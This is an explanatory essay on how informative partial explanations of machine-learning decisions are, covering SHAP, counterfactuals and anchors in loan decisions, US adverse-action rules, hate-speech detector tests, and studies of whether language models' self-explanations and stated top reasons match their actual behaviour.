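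A counterfactual is informative if the reader knows a limit on the model's steepness and is given the model's score at the counterfactual as well as its label. A limit on steepness alone doesn't make a gradient informative, because a function could follow a straight line overall and still have tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient at one point would then describe only a wiggle.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP draws on the model's behaviour far from the input. The proof starts from the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. If every feature is continuous, like an income measured to arbitrary precision, a random applicant has no chance of sharing such a value. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled applicant in its own tiny region, assign any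 label there, and adjust its outputs elsewhere to produce the required SHAP values. The trees that share the SHAP explanation can then fit random labels as well as the larger set could, so the complexity stays the same.

This argument fails for yes-or-no features, because everyone with a guarantor shares the value x2 = 1. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative when the model is constant on each cell of a known grid, and a form with three boxes amounts to a grid of eight cells. But the proof requires a sample size of at least the number of cells minus one. For 20 boxes that is 1,048,575 applicants, so SHAP could provide very little information.

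SHAP can also fail on a grid if features depend on each other. In another of their examples, two features are always equal, so all real cases lie on the diagonal of the grid. SHAP also uses the model's outputs off the diagonal, so someone could change those outputs to produce different SHAP values without changing the decision in any real case.

In the favourable cases, an explanation can reveal the whole rule even when some of the features it cites, like the guarantor, are neither necessary nor sufficient. Suppose the applicant knows that the bank adds up weighted features and approves anyone who reaches 0.5. The bank tells her that her score was 0.6 and that the gradient is 0.4 for income, 0.1 for the guarantor and 0.1 for the deposit. Only one weighted sum fits these figures, so she now knows the whole rule. She can work out that neither the guarantor nor the deposit was necessary or sufficient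 for her approval, and that she would need the guarantor if she lost her deposit.

### Where the test and the scores disagree

A feature or rule can also score well on sufficiency and fail the complexity test. Suppose a bank truthfully states that 99% of applicants with a high income and low debt get a loan. This is an anchor with exceptions, so by the complexity test it is not informative if the model could be a tree of any depth. Yet every tree consistent with the statement approves 99% of such applicants, so anyone can predict the decision for a randomly chosen one with 99% confidence. If half of all applicants get loans, the statement provides 0.99 of the 1 bit available.

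The complexity test doesn't detect this because it picks the best-fitting function after drawing the sample. For any small group of applicants, some decision tree refuses all of them and still approves 99% of applicants overall. An applicant who suspects the bank of making exceptions for people like her could reasonably worry about such a tree. But it is wrong to call the explanation "not informative" for someone who only wants to know the odds of approval.

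Anchors without exceptions pass the test even for very flexible models, such as trees of any depth, because they are sufficient sets and fix the model's output over a whole region of inputs. A plain counterfactual that changes one feature proves that the feature was necessary, but it fixes the output at only one more input. When such models have continuous features, a single point has no effect on the complexity, so the counterfactual fails the test. This failure doesn't matter to someone who wants to reverse a refusal and can make exactly the change the counterfactual describes.

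Günther and colleagues discuss the objection that a local explanation should account for one decision and need not reveal anything about the rest of the function. They reply that LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals all probe the model at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily restricts what the model can do there. They add that they aim to judge explanation methods, and that it may be impossible to judge explanations formally if each one is considered on its own.

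The reply justifies the test as a way to compare methods, but it doesn't show that a person with one question learns nothing. The follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), gives a better answer. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She finds a job that pays $55,000 and saves $5,000 a year. When she reapplies two years later, she has the $14,000, but her age and income no longer match the input the bank described. Although she cares only about her own decision, she needs to know how the model behaves for inputs near the counterfactual.

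Günther and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that, for the explanation types in the table, a reader who can't rule out an extremely irregular model gets no guarantee about its behaviour at other particular inputs. This holds even if the developer is honest, because the reader can't see how irregular the model is.

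### Explanations that hold over a region

One might instead demand an explanation that identifies the model completely, but this is unrealistic for large systems. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that, apart from small terms,

(the model's average error) + (length of a complete explanation) ≥ (complexity of the task)

They measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct outputs. The complexity of the task is the average length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. If the task is complex and the model performs well, a complete explanation has to be long. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. The complexity test is compatible with this advice because an explanation can pass the test without identifying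 the model.

For the woman saving towards her next application, the part that matters is a region of similar inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a limit δ such that, for any two inputs x and y within r of the original,

(difference between their explanations) ≤ δ × (distance between x and y)

A gradient with this guarantee is informative over all differentiable functions with limited steepness, whereas the gradient alone is not. A counterfactual also becomes informative if the provider guarantees that no closer input gets a different decision, because every closer input then gets the original decision. Practical search programs don't guarantee this.

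Many attributions already describe a region implicitly. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler function near the input. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. A reader who sees only the importance scores doesn't know how large the neighbourhood or the error is. If she had a guaranteed limit on the error throughout a stated neighbourhood, she could rule out every function that differs from the approximation by more than that limit anywhere in the neighbourhood.

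In the 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues propose giving people such guarantees in plain language on an "explanation card". In their example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses an applicant because she has no savings, and the explanation advises her to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this will work as long as her savings are above that amount and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might change the result. The card also states that applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks get the same refusal and advice.

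The guarantee behind the card is that the model approves every input in a box around the counterfactual. The box is therefore a sufficient set for the new decision, not the original one. The card also shows that, under this model, opening a checking account could hurt an applicant's chances, which few applicants would expect.

An applicant still has to trust the bank's description of the region. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study whether outsiders could check explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and looking for inconsistencies. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes, and the results are discouraging.

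The regions on an explanation card come from one input and its counterfactual. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen and colleagues search for a region that describes the model more broadly. Their method, SNRE, looks for a region A of inputs and a range B of outputs, such as a predicted probability of at least 0.8. Inputs inside A should give outputs in B, and inputs outside A should not. It scores a pair by

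P(output in B | input drawn from A) × P(output not in B | input drawn from outside A)

SNRE did well on test data, since a region that has nothing to do with the output scores at most 0.25. It scored 0.988 on a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, 0.982 on loan delinquency, 0.950 on phishing websites, and 0.750 on German Credit. These were the highest scores among the 18 methods compared, although the next best on German Credit was close at 0.720. FANS and LENS scored 0.546 and 0.507 on German Credit, but they select features instead of regions, so the researchers had to turn their selections into boxes first.

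Chen and colleagues also used these regions to study models. On German Credit, they looked for unlabelled customers whom the model confidently placed in the target class but who lay just outside A. Labelling these customers and retraining improved the model more steadily than labelling random customers or those with the least certain predictions. In a separate test on artificial data, they compared the regions before and after further training. The overlap was 0.733 after cautious retraining, 0.573 after moderate retraining and 0.586 after aggressive retraining. The regions therefore changed when the model did, but the overlap was slightly higher after aggressive retraining than after moderate retraining, the reverse of the expected order.

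On German Credit, these regions had a sufficiency score of 0.882 and a necessity score of 0.861, so more than a tenth of the inputs on each side of the boundary were exceptions to the explanation. Like an anchor with exceptions, such a region would probably fail the complexity test for a sufficiently flexible model, although it clearly helped the researchers choose which customers to label.

The regions may also be hard to read. The boundary is a curved surface given by a quadratic formula, which has 231 coefficients for 20 features. SNRE learns to leave out features that contribute little, and with five features left the formula would have 21 coefficients. An engineer could manage that, but a loan applicant would need someone to translate it into statements like those on an explanation card.

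## What partial explanations are good for in use

An engineer choosing which customers to label and an applicant planning to reapply need different things from an explanation. A feature can still be good enough for a particular purpose if it fails the test of necessity, sufficiency, or both.

### Telling refused borrowers why

Someone who wants to reverse a bank's refusal of credit needs to know what was necessary for that decision, or more exactly, a complete set of changes that would lead the bank to decide differently. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, instead requires the lender to give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the lender must disclose its principal reasons, and these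 must accurately describe factors that it actually considered or scored. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender must tell a credit applicant more than that she missed the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards, as America's Credit Unions notes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without adding that hers was too short.

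The CFPB does not require a lender's reasons for refusing an applicant to be necessary or sufficient for the refusal. A lender that uses a scoring system can compare the refused applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, then name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The lender can also use the averages for all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results.

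The loan rule is a scoring system of this kind, with a pass mark of 0.5. Applicants who just pass have an income and either a guarantor or a deposit. If those two groups are equally large, their combined average is 0.4 points for income and 0.05 each for guarantor and deposit. The refused applicants fall short of these averages as follows.

| Refused applicant has | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on guarantor | Shortfall on deposit | What would reverse the refusal |
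|---|---|---|---|---|
| an income only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | a guarantor or a deposit |
| a guarantor and a deposit | 0.4 | none | none | an income |
| a guarantor only | 0.4 | none | 0.05 | an income |
| a deposit only | 0.4 | 0.05 | none | an income |
| nothing | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | an income, plus a guarantor or a deposit |

Income is by far the largest shortfall for all four applicants who lack one. A notice that gave only this reason would serve three of them well, because an income would get them the loan. It would mislead the applicant who has nothing, because she would still be refused. Listing every shortfall would help her, but the applicant with only a guarantor would then read that her missing deposit counted against her. Adding a deposit would not have got her the loan, and with an income she wouldn't need one.

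When a scoring system adds up points, a factor's shortfall from the average for all applicants is its SHAP value for the total score with the sign reversed. So the CFPB in effect already accepts a feature attribution as a statement of reasons, at least for simple scoring systems.

A lender's notice of its reasons for denying credit is more useful for checking facts than for planning. If the lender cites delinquent debts, the applicant can find out whether she has any and dispute the record if she doesn't. For this purpose, the lender must have used the reason it cites, but the reason need not have been decisive.

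The duty to give reasons remains, although in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew some of its guidance about it, including a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and a later one on sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency also amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from July 21. None of the three principal changes that the law firm Orrick lists in *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the statement of reasons. They concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose lending programmes.

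From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This will make the facts easier to check, but a complete list of data doesn't show which items mattered to the decision.

### Anticipating a classifier's errors

People who maintain a classifier can use both necessity and sufficiency scores, because each can reveal a different kind of fault. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues showed this for hate-speech detectors in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022). In one of their examples, "I hate women", the word "women" should be fairly necessary for a good detector's decision, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because mentioning women is not hateful. If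 the word is too sufficient, the detector will probably flag harmless sentences about women. If it is not necessary enough, the detector will probably flag angry sentences about anything.

The researchers trained six detectors based on the language model BERT. On each of three datasets, they trained one detector for hate speech and one for abusive language in general. They took openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims from HateCheck, a suite of test sentences built from hand-written templates. For each detector, they scored the word for the group in every sentence it had correctly flagged.

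To measure necessity, they replaced that word, sometimes along with others, and counted how often the detector changed its answer. To measure sufficiency, they kept the word, replaced others, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The replacements came from a language model they had trained only on inoffensive text, so that a new phrase was unlikely to be hateful itself. For example, "I hate women" could become "I hate crying" or "I hate surprises".

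Finally, they ran the detectors on neutral and positive sentences about the same groups, such as "I live with two Muslims".

| Detector | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
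| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The low scores were as informative as the high ones. Where "women" had a sufficiency of 0.34 or less, the detector flagged only 2% of harmless sentences about women. An engineer who dismissed those scores as too low to explain anything would have missed a correct prediction that the detector would rarely flag such sentences.

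The rank correlation between sufficiency and false alarms across the twelve combinations of detector and group is about 0.98, calculated from the published averages. The same calculation gives about 0.79 for SHAP scores and 0.60 for LIME scores. Twelve combinations from six detectors are too few to estimate these differences precisely, but they suggest that ordinary importance scores also gave some indication of false alarms.

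SHAP's warning could still fail in particular cases. It gave "Muslims" almost the same average score in two of the abuse detectors, 0.39 for Founta and 0.37 for Davidson, yet the Founta detector flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson detector only 22%. The SHAP scores did not reflect how differently the two detectors used the word. Its sufficiency was 0.82 for Founta and 0.41 for Davidson, while its necessity was 0.65 and 0.83.

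Low necessity was a less reliable sign of the other kind of fault. The Founta abuse detector had the lowest necessity scores, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and it flagged 37% of sentences that attacked objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". The Vidgen hate detector had the highest scores, 0.96 and 0.97, and flagged none of these sentences. But the Vidgen abuse detector also flagged none, with scores of 0.82 for both groups. It did flag 61% of insults aimed at individuals, but it was trained to find abuse, so these can hardly be counted as errors.

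Balkır and colleagues had also predicted that identity words would be less necessary for abuse than for hate speech, since abuse can target anyone. This held for every dataset and group except one. In the Davidson detectors, the necessity of "women" was 0.58 for hate speech and 0.82 for abuse.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because BERT is from a much older generation of models and the study covered only English text and two groups. Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to large language models, which can make a decision and then generate reasons for it. Pawar and colleagues cite the hate-speech study as earlier work, but they ask whether the generated reasons match the scores rather than whether the scores predict mistakes.

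### Predicting a model's answer to a new question

Someone who relies on a model may want to predict what it will do with a new input. Researchers call the extent to which an explanation helps with this its simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input.

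What a user needs to know about the features named in an explanation depends on how the input changes. If the named features stay the same and others change, she needs to know how sufficient the named features were for the decision. If only the named features change, she needs to know how necessary they were. If both named and other features change, neither score for a single feature is enough, and she needs to know how the features combine.

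Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested counterfactual simulation with explanations that language models wrote in their own words. These explanations raise a problem similar to that of importance scores, because they can leave out or misstate what produced the answer. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

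In the study's human experiment, 28 volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer. They then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered version of the question, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers altered each of 50 questions in seven ways. For example, they replaced a word with a near-synonym, changed "all birds" to "some birds", or added a relevant fact. For three of the seven, they asked a language model to write a variation.

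Accuracy rose from 61.4% without the explanations to 63.4% with them, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Accuracy rose for five kinds of alteration, stayed the same for one and fell for one. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth call the gain in accuracy modest and uneven, and say their sample was too small to measure small effects well.

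The gap between the two results supports part of the case against partial explanations. People became much more confident that they understood the model, but their understanding improved only slightly, if at all. On questions that changed an assumption, such as asking about a president instead of a king, they predicted correctly 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

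The volunteers' comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned that a US programme provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to predict the model's answer about whether students are guaranteed lunch at school. The fact worked like one member of a sufficient set, and the new question supplied the other members.

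Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. A volunteer who had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align" couldn't tell whether the model would still give that answer after one condition changed. She was in the same position as the applicant who knows that her guarantor has a Shapley value of 1/6 but not what the guarantor has to be combined with.

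Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

Hong and Roth also had two language models make the same kind of prediction, and the gains were much larger. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15. They also made both models less likely to predict that the original answer would be repeated. This tendency fell by 20 to 30 points when the original answer had been wrong and a language model had written the new question.

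These gains are weak evidence about people. On the questions that both had answered, the language model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, and random guesses would match half the time. The language models also first decided whether they could infer an answer, so some of their improvement may come from being more willing to guess.

This matters because researchers often use a model as a cheap substitute for human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a second model to predict the first and uses its success with each type of explanation to estimate how useful that type would be to people. Another reason for caution is that language models used in this way "can bypass explanations", according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). A model that can already guess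 the answer doesn't need to learn anything from the explanation. The same paper mentions a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues in which explanations helped more with tasks requiring a skill than with those requiring knowledge.

A test that uses a single explanation may also be harder than what most users face, since an engineer usually gets to know a classifier over many decisions. The test in *ConSim* (2025) is closer to ordinary use. A person or a language model reads a description of the task, studies examples of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts its outputs for new cases.

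### The top three reasons that language models give

Banks and other firms have begun to use language models to make recommendations and to monitor other AI systems. A supervisor may use the reasons a model gives to decide whether an output needs further review. To check such reasons against the models' behaviour, Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY designed two tasks, matching clients with advisors and rating the risk of prompts.

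For the study, researchers created 100 client profiles, each with 18 details such as age, income and financial goals, and gave the models 13 advisors to choose from. They also created 100 prompts that combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages from eight categories, such as requests for illegal advice or attempts to extract data. Risk ratings ran from 1 to 5. The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

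The models had to rank their top three factors from a fixed list, which made their answers much more stable. When the researchers repeated the question in the advisor task, about 24% of the top-three positions changed with the list, compared with about 93% when models used their own words. Some of the changes without the list were only changes of wording.

To measure a factor's necessity in a client profile, the researchers replaced its value with the most different one available. For example, they changed the lowest income band to the highest, and a business owner to someone who did not own a business. In the prompts, they deleted the risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the other 17 details in a profile with the word "unknown", or kept one risky passage in a prompt and deleted the rest. They always kept the advisors and the ordinary request. They ran each altered input three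 times. The necessity score was the share of valid answers that changed, and the sufficiency score was the share that stayed the same.

| Result, averaged over the eight models | Advisors, necessity | Advisors, sufficiency | Prompts, necessity | Prompts, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's order and the order by score | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Cases in which an unnamed factor beat the weakest named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

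With three factors and no ties, a correlation of 1 means that the two orders agree, and swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.5. An average of 0.35 is therefore worse than always putting one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, but better than the average of 0 expected from a random order. Models differed widely. On the prompts, Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of only 0.014 with necessity, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.755 with sufficiency.

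For the advisor task, the percentage in the second row comes from comparing the strongest of 15 unnamed details with the weakest of three named ones. A model that picked three details at random would include the three strongest only once in 816 attempts, so it would nearly always fail this comparison, apart from ties. A failure rate of 58% is much better than chance. The scores are also rough because they are based on three trials, so the highest of the 15 is probably due partly to luck. The percentages for the prompts are lower partly because each prompt has few risky passages, and a model that names three out of four can leave out only one.

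A client who wanted a different recommendation would still find the explanation useful. Changing the detail that the model named first led to a different advisor in 73% of trials, compared with 58% for the second and 48% for the third. These necessity scores are much higher than those of the top features in the 2021 German-Credit experiment, although the output can change in more ways with 13 possible advisors than with two credit ratings. But changing the strongest unnamed detail led to a different advisor in 70% of trials, and the client could not have identified that detail from the explanation.

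The named details did much less to preserve a recommendation. When the model saw only one of them, with everything else masked, it chose the same advisor in 26% of trials on average. Choosing at random among 13 advisors would give about 8%, but that may not be the right comparison, because a model given no details about a client may still favour one or two advisors. Its choices with all 18 details masked would give a better base rate.

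Pawar and colleagues also compared sets of three details. Average necessity was 0.584 for the three named details and 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones, and average sufficiency was 0.264 and 0.261. So there was often another set of three that looked almost equally good. But the researchers averaged scores for individual details and didn't change all three at once. Two details that can substitute for each other, like the guarantor and the deposit, would therefore look weak in this comparison even if changing both always reversed the decision.

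The explanations were more reliable taken together than individually. For each client detail, Pawar and colleagues compared how often the models named it with how much it mattered on average. The correlation was 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. Someone who collected the explanations for many clients would get a fairly accurate picture of which details drive the recommendations, even though many explanations left out an influential detail.

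Those correlations were lower for the prompts, at 0.690 and 0.500. The models named attempts to get around their safety rules (jailbreaks) more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the models may name the risk that seems most critical instead of the one with the most influence. A supervisor who relied on the explanations would then spend too much time on jailbreaks.

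More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors but not always order them. In the advisor task, it left out a more sufficient detail in 76% of cases with no reasoning and in 40% at the highest setting. For the prompts, the share fell from 25% to 3%. The correlation between its ordering of the advisor details and their necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then dropped to 0.353 at high effort.

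In a smaller trial, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every available factor for 40 clients and 40 prompts. For 55% of the clients, a factor ranked below third was more necessary than at least one of the top three. The researchers treat this as exploratory, and it doesn't show that a longer list would be better.

### How much depends on the size of the change

As with other classifiers, the necessity scores depended on the replacement values. Pawar and colleagues repeated part of the test on Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 with milder changes. In the client profiles, they moved a value to the next band instead of the opposite end of the scale. The necessity of the first-named detail fell from 0.573 to 0.412, but it still scored highest and the third-named detail lowest. A client who can realistically move up only one income band should therefore expect less from the explanation than the main results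 suggest.

The milder change replaced a risky passage in the prompt with a different expression of the same kind of risk. With this change, the first risk the model named had a necessity of 0.311, compared with 0.706 when the replacement came from a contrasting category. The second and third risks scored 0.331 and 0.307, so the order in which the model named the risks no longer made any difference.

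Rewording a passage changed the rating about three times in ten, though possibly by only a single point. If only the category of risk mattered, rewording would not have changed the rating, and these scores would have been close to 0. Some of what the main test counted as the necessity of a risk may therefore have been sensitivity to wording, which none of the eight named categories can explain.

Pawar and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. Each score rests on three trials and records whether an output changed, not by how much. All the clients and prompts were synthetic, and other tasks or later models may give different results. The researchers can't release the exact data, so nobody outside BNY can repeat the tests on the same cases. They also didn't test whether people understand the explanations or make better decisions with them, and Hong and Roth's volunteers gained little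 in those respects.

The paper concludes that the reasons contain "useful but inconsistent information" and that supervisors should treat them as claims to test, not as a verified account of the decision. Testing one named factor with its method takes six more queries, three with the factor changed and three with the other details masked. A supervisor could reasonably run these for an important output, and would learn whether the factor was necessary, sufficient or neither in that case.
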